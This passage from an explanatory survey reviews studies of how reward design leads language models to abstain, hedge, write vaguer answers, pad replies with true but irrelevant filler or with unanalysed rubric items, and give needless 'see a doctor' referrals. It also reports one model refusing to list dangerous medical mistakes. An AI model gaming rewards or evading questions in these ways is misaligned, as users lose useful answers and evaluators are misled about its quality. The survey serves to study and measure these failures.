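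| Model | Reward | Abstained, easy | Abstained, medium | Abstained, hard | Right, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | Correctness only | 0.2% | 2% | 6% | 21% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Brier-1 | 0.8% | 12% | 25% | 19% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Brier-2 | 3% | 32% | 53% | 14% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Correctness only | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 17% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Brier-1 | 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 21% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Brier-2 | 11% | 50% | 67% | 7% |

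With the Brier score alone, both models abstained on more than 90% of questions at every level. The exact rates depend on the judge. A second judge, a larger Qwen 3 model, classed 84% of Gemma's Brier-2 replies to hard questions as abstentions, compared with 67% for the first judge.

Comparing copies gives a rough estimate of how often the model would have been right on the questions it skipped. On hard questions, Qwen 3 abstained 47 percentage points more often with Brier-2 than with correctness only, and its accuracy was about 7.5 points lower. If nothing else differed between the copies, it would have been right on about 16% of the additional hard questions it skipped and 38% of the medium ones. Both figures are below 50%, so the model, like model A in the opening example, was skipping questions it would usually have got wrong. This was mostly a sensible response to its reward, and the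 developer's mistake was to set a threshold without realizing it.

"Unknown" may also seem the more honest reply when both relevant documents are missing. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should then say with full confidence that it lacks the information, or guess and report a confidence near zero. Their grader never accepts the first option, which settles the question for training.

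### Where the models kept answering

Brier-2 did not have this effect everywhere. The next table shows Qwen 2.5's overall accuracy on all four datasets. BigMath and DeepMath-103K are math datasets, and the plain HotpotQA dataset keeps all ten documents.

| Dataset | Correctness only | Brier-2 | Log-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 67.4% | 67.1% | 63.4% |
| HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.1% | 64.7% |
| HotpotQA-Modified | 42.0% | 28.6% | 9.5% |
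| DeepMath-103K | 42.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Tan and colleagues leave the reasons for future work, but the pattern resembles the race between improving and giving up that Bottman and Oblomkov described. With Brier-2, answering earns more than giving up when the chance of being right is above 50%. With Log-1, the threshold is about 65%. On BigMath and HotpotQA, the model could learn to get about two thirds of the questions right, so answering earned more on average than giving up, or nearly as much. On the other two datasets, its accuracy stayed below 44% with every reward. The model also seems to have applied one policy to a whole dataset more than the theory would suggest. With Brier-2, it kept answering questions in the hardest third of BigMath, where it was right only 32% of the time and giving up would often have earned more.

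Whether the collapse is partial or total may depend on how easily a model can recognise a hard question. In HotpotQA-Modified, a missing document is a visible clue that a question is hard. In DeepMath-103K, the difficulty labels predict this model's accuracy poorly. When trained for correctness only, it got 53% of the easy problems right, 39% of the medium ones and 42% of the hard ones. A model that can't tell which problems to skip may skip them all, as Che and colleagues found with the three-way reward.

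Some results don't fit this pattern. Gemma trained with Log-1 got 42% of HotpotQA-Modified right, far below 65%, but abstained on only 4% of the questions. It trained for only 60 steps, compared with 500 for Qwen 2.5, but that was long enough for Brier-2 to have an effect. Qwen 3 showed no sign of giving up on DeepMath-103K, where it abstained on less than 1% of the problems and got 69% right with Brier-2 and 79% with Log-1. The correctness-only copy can't serve as a baseline here because more than half of its replies were badly formatted.

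### A safe reward can still leave questions unanswered

Under Brier-1, abstaining never scores higher on average than an honest attempt, but training Qwen 3 on this reward only reduced its abstention rate on the hard questions from 27% to 25%. Training for correctness alone reduced it to 6%. The size of the incentive probably explains the difference. An honest attempt at a question with a 10% chance of success scores 0.10 on average under the correctness reward but only 0.01 under Brier-1.

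Another reward that meets all three conditions did worse. It gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, which punishes confident errors severely. With this reward, Qwen 2.5 got 26% of DeepMath-103K right, compared with 42% when only correctness counted. Tan and colleagues suggest that severe penalties push the model towards low-confidence replies, which are less often correct, so it has fewer right answers to learn from. They didn't measure abstention in this model, so the lower accuracy could come from slow learning or from giving up. But dropping the confidence term left the model overconfident on HotpotQA-Modified, where the copy trained only for correctness stated an average confidence of about 97% and was right 42% of the time.

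A model may also report low confidence because it misreads the scale. In three discarded runs, Qwen 2.5's confidence settled at around 10 on a scale of 0 to 100, even as its accuracy improved, though its written analysis often expressed great confidence in the same answers. Tan and colleagues think it had misread the scale as running from 0 to 10. When they repeated the runs from the same starting point, the problem mostly disappeared.

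### Setting a threshold on purpose

Some developers will want a model to give up when it is unlikely to be right. Tan and colleagues propose choosing a threshold p, taking a safe reward, and subtracting what a right or wrong answer would earn at confidence p. They say this makes abstaining the better choice below p. If the safe reward is Brier-1, however, an honest answer with confidence c earns (c − p)² on average and "Unknown" at zero confidence earns p², so answering earns more only when c is above 2p. A developer who asked for a threshold of 50% would get the plain Brier score plus a constant, and that score drove accuracy to zero in their own experiments.

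Changing the weight on the Brier penalty is more reliable. A threshold of t requires a weight of 1/(1 − t), so a developer who wants the model to answer only when it is more than 75% confident would use a weight of 4.

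## Factuality rewards that lead to shorter and vaguer answers

The rewards described so far apply to questions with one short answer. A biography or report may contain dozens of claims, and a model can write one while avoiding errors by leaving out claims it is unsure of or wording them too vaguely to be proved wrong. Whether this earns more reward depends on how the grader combines the scores for individual claims.

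### How graders score a long answer

Most automatic graders follow FActScore, a method that Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023. A language model splits the answer into single claims. For example, a sentence about an astronaut's role on Apollo 11 might become one claim about the role and another about the year. The grader then searches Wikipedia or the web for evidence on each claim, and a model checks whether the evidence supports it. The score, called factual precision, is the share of supported claims.

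An answer that makes one safe, correct claim scores 100%. An answer that makes 50 claims and gets 45 right scores 90%, although it gives the reader 45 times as many facts.

An answer's expected precision is the average of its claims' chances of being right, so any claim below the average lowers it. If a model is 99% sure of one claim and 90% sure of another, its expected precision is 99% if it states only the first and 94.5% if it states both. Under exam scoring with a penalty of 1, the second claim would add 0.8 points on average. A model that maximizes precision should state only the claim it is surest of, whereas under Chow's rule it would state every claim above the threshold.

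Some trainers use a stricter reward that gives 1 point if every claim in the answer is right and 0 otherwise. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being right, an answer with 1 claim earns the point 98% of the time, one with 10 claims 82%, and one with 50 claims 36%.

Precision also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) compared normal answers to open-ended questions with versions that lacked key information. Precision barely changed, from 82.7% to 82.9%. Recall, which measures how much of the needed information an answer includes, fell from 40.9% to 29.9%.

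### Precision, detail and relevance in one reward

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model rewarded for factuality alone learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers, because producing one correct fact is far easier than producing 50 without an error. If detail is rewarded as well, a model could recite the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, added that few details were available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

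The researchers, most of them at Meta, therefore combined three terms:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μw

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that have support. The first term measures precision and the second measures detail. In the third term, w is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. This term is meant to keep answers relevant and helpful. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

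The researchers added 1 to T to avoid dividing by zero, but this also weakens the one-claim shortcut. A single correct claim now scores 1/2, while an answer with 45 correct claims out of 50 scores 45/51, or 0.88. A short answer can still score higher, since one with ten safe, correct claims scores 10/11, or 0.91.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, was trained with different weights and tested on six sets of questions that call for long answers. The last column shows how often GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

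| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, higher weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The main model was rewarded for precision and relevance, with no separate reward for detail, and still achieved a 23% gain in supported claims. A model rewarded only for precision and detail scored higher on both, but the judge liked its answers least. It had inflated the two scores with general statements that were true but less relevant.

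In the table, supported claims rose even when only precision counted, so it doesn't show the shortening that the researchers describe. The extra 1 in the denominator may be the reason. There is clearer evidence from an earlier stage of training, in which they had the model write ten answers to each question and trained it to imitate the most precise one. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, and supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer.

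### Two remedies for brief answers

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem as an evasive strategy, in which the model reduced its errors by giving answers that were too brief or uninformative. In long-form tasks, an answer earned 1 point only if every claim had support, and lost up to 0.2 points if it contained little information. A sparse answer with no errors therefore earned at least 0.8, while a detailed answer with a single error earned nothing.

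After training, two small models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, had higher precision on all three tests of long answers and made fewer claims. Multiplying precision by the number of claims, before and after training, gives the average number of supported claims per answer. The remaining claims are unsupported.

| Test | Model | Supported, before | Supported, after | Unsupported, before | Unsupported, after |
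|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied document | MiMo-7B | 12.1 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Questions about a supplied document | Qwen3-4B | 7.1 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| LongFact (several paragraphs on a topic) | MiMo-7B | 19.7 | 14.5 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| LongFact (several paragraphs on a topic) | Qwen3-4B | 20.3 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Biographies | MiMo-7B | 3.8 | 3.1 | 15.9 | 8.2 |
| Biographies | Qwen3-4B | 4.8 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 1.9 |

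On biographies, where both models had mostly been wrong, the cuts removed many errors with little loss of correct facts, and Qwen even stated more correct facts than before. On the other two tests, 71% to 80% of the removed claims had been correct. A reader who minds an error about as much as they value a correct fact would have wanted those claims kept, but a reader who minds errors nine times as much would not. Some of the removed claims may also have been details that nobody needed.

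The share of answers without any error is harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues counted refusals as error-free. For Qwen's biographies, this share rose from 5% to 44%, but they also found that the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of these questions. Refusals therefore account for roughly two thirds of the 44%.

The researchers tried two ways of making the answers fuller. In one, a language model was told to ignore accuracy and give a point to each answer that was more informative than the original model's. This did not noticeably raise the number of claims. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge kept choosing the shorter answers because the original ones contained so many errors, which would mean it did not ignore accuracy.

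The other remedy used the ratio of claims in the new answer to claims in the original model's answer, capped at 1. It made the answers longer but produced the lowest accuracy on all three tests. This is unsurprising, because the ratio counts false claims as well as true ones. Under an all-or-nothing reward, an answer that already contains one error isn't penalized for more, and each added claim raises the ratio until it reaches the cap. The detail term in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward counts only supported claims, so padding an answer with false claims doesn't increase it, though padding with irrelevant true claims still does.

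### True claims about the wrong subject

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested this reward and four other published training methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They graded the long answers with VeriScore, a successor to FActScore that checks claims against web search results. They then had a language model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the question. They call a claim filler if it is true but doesn't address what the user asked.

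Filler appeared in about two fifths of the long answers (178 to 223 of 490 biographies, depending on the training method), except with one method that had reduced the model to one-word answers. Under the Meta reward, answers with more filler claims also scored higher on average.

One prompt asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. The model replied that it might not have any information about him, explained what garden designers do, named three famous ones and apologized for knowing nothing about Suarez. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term, about the same as an answer with 13 claims that were all supported. If the model had stopped after admitting that it didn't know, its answer would have contained no claims and scored 0. When a prompt asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84.

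These answers came from a run in which Amatya and colleagues left out the relevance term. Including it changed little, because it adds at most 0.1. An admission of ignorance could therefore earn at most 0.1, compared with 0.93 for the same admission followed by a lecture on garden design. A grader looking at precision would also miss that the model had abstained.

This shows that the reward favours filler, but not that training on it produced more. The untrained model wrote filler too. Removing irrelevant claims cut its supported claims per biography from 12.0 to 10.6, and cut those of the model trained on the Meta reward from 10.1 to 9.0. Amatya and colleagues gave that model only about a tenth of the original training and adjusted only a small set of added weights, so a fully trained model might have exploited the reward more. The figure of two fifths is probably too high. Two of the researchers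 checked a sample of claims by hand, and where they agreed with each other, they confirmed only 55% of the "irrelevant" labels, compared with 99% of the "relevant" ones.

*Core* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) described this weakness before anyone trained on such rewards at scale. It pointed out that a biography of Joe Biden could get perfect precision by repeating ten times that he is human. Models trained for the paper to write obvious or repetitive text reached more than 80% precision while conveying almost nothing. The paper's remedy counts a claim only if it is informative and doesn't repeat another. This would exclude the ten statements about Biden but not irrelevant facts about the Shaolin Temple, which are informative, so a grader also needs a separate test of relevance.

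*Eat Your Precision* (2026) counts part of an answer toward precision only if it is both correct and necessary. The paper addresses rewards based on rubrics, the weighted lists of criteria that medical benchmarks also use. Models can exploit these rewards in the opposite way, by padding an answer until it happens to satisfy every item. The proposed reward is a weighted harmonic mean of this stricter precision and the share of the rubric covered. It is low whenever either part is low, so neither a single safe sentence nor a long, padded answer scores well.

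### When a short answer is honest

A model that knows three facts about a person should state only those three. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) reports a case close to this ideal. Qwen3-8B received a reward of 1 if a checking model found nothing in its answer that contradicted web documents, and 0 otherwise. After training, the average number of claims in its biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims it dropped were wrong.

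Chen, Asai and colleagues' reward, like Wang and colleagues', is all-or-nothing and so favours short answers. Wang and colleagues removed the KL term, which keeps the trained model close to the original, but Chen, Asai and colleagues kept it. When they weakened it in a separate experiment, the model produced overly short, uninformative answers. The choice of test also matters, because biographies of obscure people are the easiest place to cut errors without losing facts. The models in Wang and colleagues' study also lost few facts there.

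Counting correct claims before and after training, as these two studies do, is a simple way to tell honest brevity from evasion, but it requires the model from before training. Evaluators often have only the trained model, so they compare its answers with an outside standard instead.

One way to discourage short, evasive answers is to require a minimum level of content. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark for answers based on a supplied document, introduced such a rule, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept it in a later version. Language models first judge whether an answer sufficiently addresses the request, and an answer that fails counts as inaccurate even if every word is true. If a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell, the rule disqualifies the reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue."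 The rule is less likely to catch an answer that gives two clear reasons and leaves out three others.

Grading answers against a list of required facts is more demanding. For questions about images, Cheng and colleagues had people list the essential facts for each answer, and they report whether models covered these facts separately from whether they avoided contradictions. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 65% of its answers and covered the essential facts in 60%, compared with 59% and 68% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 was the more cautious of the two, but we can't tell from these figures whether it knew the facts it left out, because a model loses the same marks for not knowing a fact as for withholding it.

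Other graders set a target number of claims, which has the same limitation. With a target of 20, a model that knows three facts and states all three has a recall of 15%. The target is also somewhat arbitrary, since graders often use the median number of claims among the models they compare. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models could move the combined precision and recall score of identical answers by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

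The most direct standard for an answer's completeness is what the model can say. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, had a model answer each question eight times before training, split the answers into claims, and checked the claims against Wikipedia. They removed duplicates and unimportant claims from the supported ones, which left a checklist of facts the model could state. A model that knows three facts gets a checklist of about three and can score 100% by stating them. A trained model that states only three of the 30 facts on its checklist is withholding the rest.

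The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B with and without the checklist in the reward. On one of their tests, where they measured recall against a target of 32 claims, rewarding only the truth of the claims raised precision from 44% to 72% but lowered recall from 66% to 37%. Rewarding coverage of the checklist as well raised precision less, to 55%, but also raised recall slightly, to 68%. The original model could evidently state many of the facts that the truth-only version left out.

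Even so, the checklist gives only a lower bound on the facts a model can state. Eight answers to one prompt can miss facts that another prompt would elicit, and checking against Wikipedia discards true claims that Wikipedia doesn't mention. If the original model was already evasive, the checklist will be too short, and a trained model that is just as evasive will appear to state every fact it can.

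## Hedging and abstention in medical question answering

A medical question often calls for a decision as well as facts, such as whether to wait, book an appointment or call an ambulance. "See a doctor" is often the right reply, because a doctor can examine the patient and order tests. It is also the easiest reply to give, since it fits almost any complaint and is hard to mark wrong. A forced-answer test can show that a model knew the likely diagnosis, but it is less decisive here than elsewhere, because a careful doctor might also have declined to give a diagnosis without an examination.

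Graders seldom penalize needless deferral. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model sort 12,956 grading criteria by what they check. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the grader to verify a claim, or that forbid something, carried 8.6%. Under such criteria, an unnecessary "consult your doctor" usually loses no points and may earn some.

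### An abstain option on medical exams

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested whether models decline multiple-choice questions when they should. They used about 1,000 questions from MedQA, which draws on medical licensing exams, and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. Each question came in four versions: the original, the original with an added option to abstain, one with a key fact missing, and one with both changes. They used GPT-4.1-mini to pick the detail whose absence would most hinder answering and to rewrite the question without it. The answer key stayed the same, so a model that abstained because the fact was missing still lost accuracy.

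These are results on MedQA when the models answered directly, without examples.

| Model | Right, complete question | Right, abstain option added | Abstained | Right, fact missing | Right, fact missing and option added | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 80% | 0% | 69% | 65% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 69% | 3% | 56% | 53% | 4% |
| Phi-4 | 69% | 67% | 1% | 54% | 52% | 3% |
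| Qwen2.5 14B | 61% | 55% | 13% | 48% | 40% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 38% | 38% | 43% | 25% | 49% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 26% | 17% | 41% | 23% | 16% | 39% |

All four GPT models in the study abstained on 0% of questions in every setting. This is plausible, since Mohamadi and colleagues also found that no model abstained on MedQA, regardless of the stated penalty. The prompt probably contributed, because it stated that one option was correct, included the instruction to "make your best effort and select the correct answer", and gave no guidance on when to abstain.

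The Qwen models abstained far more, but mostly for reasons other than the missing clue. Qwen2.5 7B declined 38% of the complete questions and 49% of those with the most useful clue removed, an increase of only 11 percentage points. Qwen3 0.6B abstained slightly less when the clue was missing.

Giving Qwen2.5 7B the option to abstain cut its right answers on complete questions by 16 percentage points. If its other answers stayed the same, it would have been right on about 42% of the questions it declined. Under Chow's rule, abstaining on those questions was better on average for any wrong-answer penalty above about 0.7 points, which is a low threshold for medicine. The model was right on 62% of the questions it chose to answer, compared with 54% when it had to answer everything.

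A different prompt changed the figures a great deal. When asked to reason step by step, the same model abstained on 60% of the complete questions and its accuracy fell from 53% to 27%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt brought abstention back down to 17%. The step-by-step prompt also told models that they need only output the option, so it may not have produced much reasoning. The GPT models' results with this prompt need particular caution, because GPT-4.1's accuracy without examples is identical to four decimal places whether or not the fact is missing, which suggests a copying error.

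Machcha and colleagues also measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible answers. The researchers use questions with known answers to find a cutoff that the right option's probability reaches about 90% of the time. For a new question, the set contains every option at or above that cutoff. If the cutoff is 8% and a model gives five options probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10%, 3% and 2%, the set contains the first three. A larger set indicates a less certain model.

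Adding the abstain option enlarged the sets much more than removing a fact did, and the researchers conclude that offering abstention makes models more uncertain. But some of that growth comes from the method. "Abstain" was not the right answer to the original questions, so any probability the models gave it was taken from the real answers. That lowers the cutoff and lets more options into the sets. In some runs, GPT-4o-mini's sets contained all five options before the change and all six after it, an increase unrelated to medical doubt.

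In a small human check of whether abstaining was medically appropriate, annotators judged that a clinician would defer, ask for more information or order tests on 38 of 49 questions with a missing fact. The Qwen models they examined abstained on seven of the 49, and five of those abstentions were appropriate, so the models abstained on 13% of the questions that called for it. Their precision was 71%, but picking seven questions at random would have given about the same result, because abstention was appropriate on 78% of the questions. Seven abstentions are also too few to show any skill in choosing, so the precision is weak support for Machcha and colleagues' reading that the models rarely abstained without need.

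### What HealthBench asks of a hedge

On an exam question, a model can only answer or leave a blank. In a consultation, it can also ask for missing information or give a conditional answer. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, covers this wider range of responses with 5,000 health conversations and criteria written by physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, including negative ones, divided by the total points available from the positive criteria.

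One of the benchmark's seven themes is hedging. Its criteria reward hedging where the facts are uncertain and penalize it where they are not, so a model can't do well by adding the same caveat to everything. Physicians also agreed on labels for the kind of uncertainty in a set of conversations. Uncertainty is reducible if more information would settle it, as when a parent asks about a dose without giving the child's weight. The best reply is then a question back to the user. Uncertainty is irreducible if medicine has no firm answer, and the best reply is a hedge. Other conversations involve no uncertainty and are best met with a plain answer.

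These labels let an evaluator distinguish a model that hedges because medicine is uncertain from one that hedges about everything. The reliability of the resulting score depends on whether physicians agree on which replies meet the criteria.

### How firm the physicians' judgments are

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians about whether a particular reply met a particular criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two physicians who did so at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases, so their agreement was better than chance, but not overwhelmingly.

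Disagreement varied with the kind of uncertainty.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds that physicians disagreed in judging a reply were 2.55 times as high when information was missing. Irreducible ambiguity, where medicine has no firm answer, left the odds practically unchanged (a factor of 1.01, with a 95% interval from 0.82 to 1.25). Of the seven themes, hedging had the lowest rate of disagreement, at 19.2%.

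Physicians disagreed most, in 30.0% of cases, on the theme of seeking context, where an evaluator most needs their judgments. When information is missing, a model can respond with a follow-up question, a conditional answer or a referral to a doctor, and any of these might be sensible or evasive.

The finding has limits. The kind of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest is specific to individual cases in ways that Borgohain and Mariathas could not predict. About 94% of cases had only two graders, so when graders disagree there is usually no majority. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the criteria applied, and those for conversations with missing information may be harder to judge. Finally, the physicians were judging whether a reply met a criterion, and their agreement on that does not prove that the criterion describes the best care.

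### A hedge that training improved

Rubrics can teach a model to hedge well. In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on about 2,000 medical dialogues. For each dialogue, their system retrieved similar cases and criteria from HealthBench, excluding the 1,000 hard cases reserved for testing. A language model used the retrieved material as examples to write criteria for the new dialogue. During reinforcement learning, another model checked each reply against these criteria, and the reward was the sum of the points.

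In one test case, a user wanted a definitive statement about saffron tea for mild depression. The original model gave one and compared the tea too favourably with antidepressants. The trained model refused to make a definitive statement, described the evidence as limited and recommended involving a clinician. The researchers print four of the 15 criteria.

| Criterion | Points | Original model | Trained model |
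|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that the tea works as well as other antidepressants | −10 | Met | Not met |
| Explains that it may support mood but is not enough as the only treatment | +8 | Not met | Met |
| Discusses trial evidence while keeping the uncertainty | +7 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends consulting a professional before using saffron for depression | +6 | Not met | Met |

On these four criteria, the original model scored −10 and the trained one +21. A stock phrase could meet only the last criterion, so a reply that merely told the user to ask a doctor would have earned 6 of the 21 points. The second and third criteria require the model to specify what is uncertain and what isn't.

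Beyond this example, the model's score for the hedging theme on the hard cases rose from 12.2 to 32.2, and to 43.8 with 28,000 training dialogues. Its overall score on those cases rose from 7.0 to 27.5 and then 37.3. But the theme score covers all the criteria for the conversations in that theme, so it doesn't isolate the quality of the hedges.

The same training also seems to have produced worse hedges. The score for communication quality fell from 57.5 to 45.3 with 2,000 dialogues. Wang and colleagues write that training tends to lengthen replies and "introduce defensive hedging", which they attribute to criteria that penalize false reassurance and missed warning signs. This is their explanation for the lower score, not a count of needless hedges. They defend the trade-off by arguing that missing an urgent symptom is more dangerous than being wordy. That is fair for emergencies, but it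 doesn't justify caveats on questions with a settled answer.

Two of their failed experiments are also relevant to evasion. In one, they trained only on the hardest 9% or so of cases. All eight replies to a question then often scored close to zero, which left the algorithm little to learn from, and the model drifted into short, defensive replies. Che and colleagues found that hard questions could lead a model to abstain when abstention was rewarded, but this drift happened without such a reward.

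The other experiment used GPT-5-Chat to write the criteria. It was reluctant to list dangerous mistakes, such as recommending an anti-inflammatory painkiller despite a suspected stomach bleed, apparently because its safety training made the request look harmful. Its rubrics therefore mostly listed general things that an answer should include. When a model refuses to list dangerous mistakes, another model trained on its rubrics may not be penalized for making them.

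### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a much less favourable result from similar training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with 20 to 30 criteria each, using a weighted sum of the criteria as the reward. They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on 34 criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. Nine of these concern hedging, and others cover, for example, whether an emergency referral is clear.

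Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A developer who followed the usual practice of reporting coverage would have seen only an improvement.

The trained model wrote about four times as much as before. It buried the decision under medical items it named but didn't analyse and material nobody had asked for. In one reply, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. When told "My baby has a fever", the model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in verbose text. The paper treats this as reward hacking, and it is padding rather than hedging. But it may leave the person asking no better off than if the model had given no decision.

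The researchers could see the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. With 30 equally weighted criteria, a model that misses an emergency loses one thirtieth of the reward and can make up the loss by adding a reminder to drink water.

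To test this explanation, the researchers kept the wording of the criteria and changed how the reward combined them. One version grouped the criteria, and the model earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. In another, the judge read the whole list and gave one score. Their method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as a short description and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that forfeits the group's points.

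| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping recovered about a third of the loss, and shorter answers recovered almost none, so length alone doesn't explain it. Every version trained by reinforcement learning still scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness.

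The untrained model would be a poor one to return to, since the researchers describe its answers as conservative and failing most requirements. A cautious, thin answer can score well on appropriateness and badly on coverage, so a medical evaluator needs to measure both. The two don't have to conflict, though. A copy trained to imitate good example answers, without reinforcement learning, reached 66.3 on appropriateness and also scored higher than the untrained model on HealthBench overall.

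The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro assigned both scores. On HealthBench's hedging criteria, it agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with one another (0.61 versus 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement). That agreement seems high enough to establish a fall of 28 points, but not to rank models that differ by one or two points.

### When the grader is right and the rubric is not

Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar reversal and separated two causes. The first is a grader that gives undeserved credit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, then had three stronger models check the criteria that the grader newly marked as satisfied. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

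Vague answers can benefit from these errors. In about 35% of the wrongly credited criteria across the study's medical and science runs, the grader had read something into the answer that wasn't there. In another 21%, the answer was merely on the right topic. A reply that suggests a diagnosis without committing to it could earn credit in either case, although the study did not measure how many answers were vague.

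The second cause is the rubric itself. The three stronger models compared answers from before and after training with the better grader. Using the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

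Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this comes from rubrics that mostly reward what an answer includes. Training raised the share of such criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while it did slightly worse on the others. They point out that a model can satisfy many safety criteria by adding boilerplate disclaimers. Their evidence is a correlation, and they didn't retrain with a better-balanced rubric to test this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up the points, because regrouping the same criteria helped. Both explanations could be right, since regrouping left most of the loss in place and neither grouping penalizes a fault that no criterion mentions.

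HealthBench is better balanced than the rubrics used in this training, but by the same classification, 76.1% of its weight still rewards the presence of something, while 22.5% rewards correctness or restraint. A high total score can hide failures on its rules against needless hedging, so results on those rules are worth reporting separately.

### What a medical evaluator should report

The most useful measure of abstention is how much the abstention rate changes when a necessary fact is removed. A single rate would make Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 0.6B look equally careful, although only Qwen2.5 7B abstained more when the fact was missing. The evaluator should also publish the exact prompt and the accuracy with and without the abstain option.

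For free-text answers, evaluators should report hedging separately for conversations with no uncertainty, irreducible uncertainty and missing information. A model that hedges equally in all three is not responding to the facts. When there is no uncertainty, each needless caveat or referral should count as a fault. When information is missing, evaluators should count replies that ask for it separately from replies that only send the user to a doctor. They should also report how often physicians disagreed about the verdict.

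Evaluators should check whether a model's hedging predicts its errors before treating it as a measure of confidence. In *MRI-Eval*, a benchmark published in May 2026, hedging language predicted errors no better than chance, so a reader who double-checked only the hedged answers would have done no better than one who picked answers to check at random. When the right answers are known, evaluators can test this simply by comparing the error rate of the hedged answers with that of the rest.

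*MedLoCoMo*, a medical benchmark from July 2026, warns that a high rate of abstention can raise its combined score. Suppose a test has 100 questions, half of which can be answered from the patient's records, and a model earns a point for each correct answer and each abstention on an unanswerable question. A model that always abstains scores 50. A model that answers 35 of the answerable questions correctly and abstains on 10 of the unanswerable ones scores 45, although only this second model gives a doctor any information about the patient. Reporting the two halves separately, as 0 and 50 for the first model and 35 and 10 for the second, makes the difference clear.

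## Balanced summaries in place of an answer on contested questions

A model can respond to a political question by summarizing what each side believes. Whether that is evasive depends on the kind of question.

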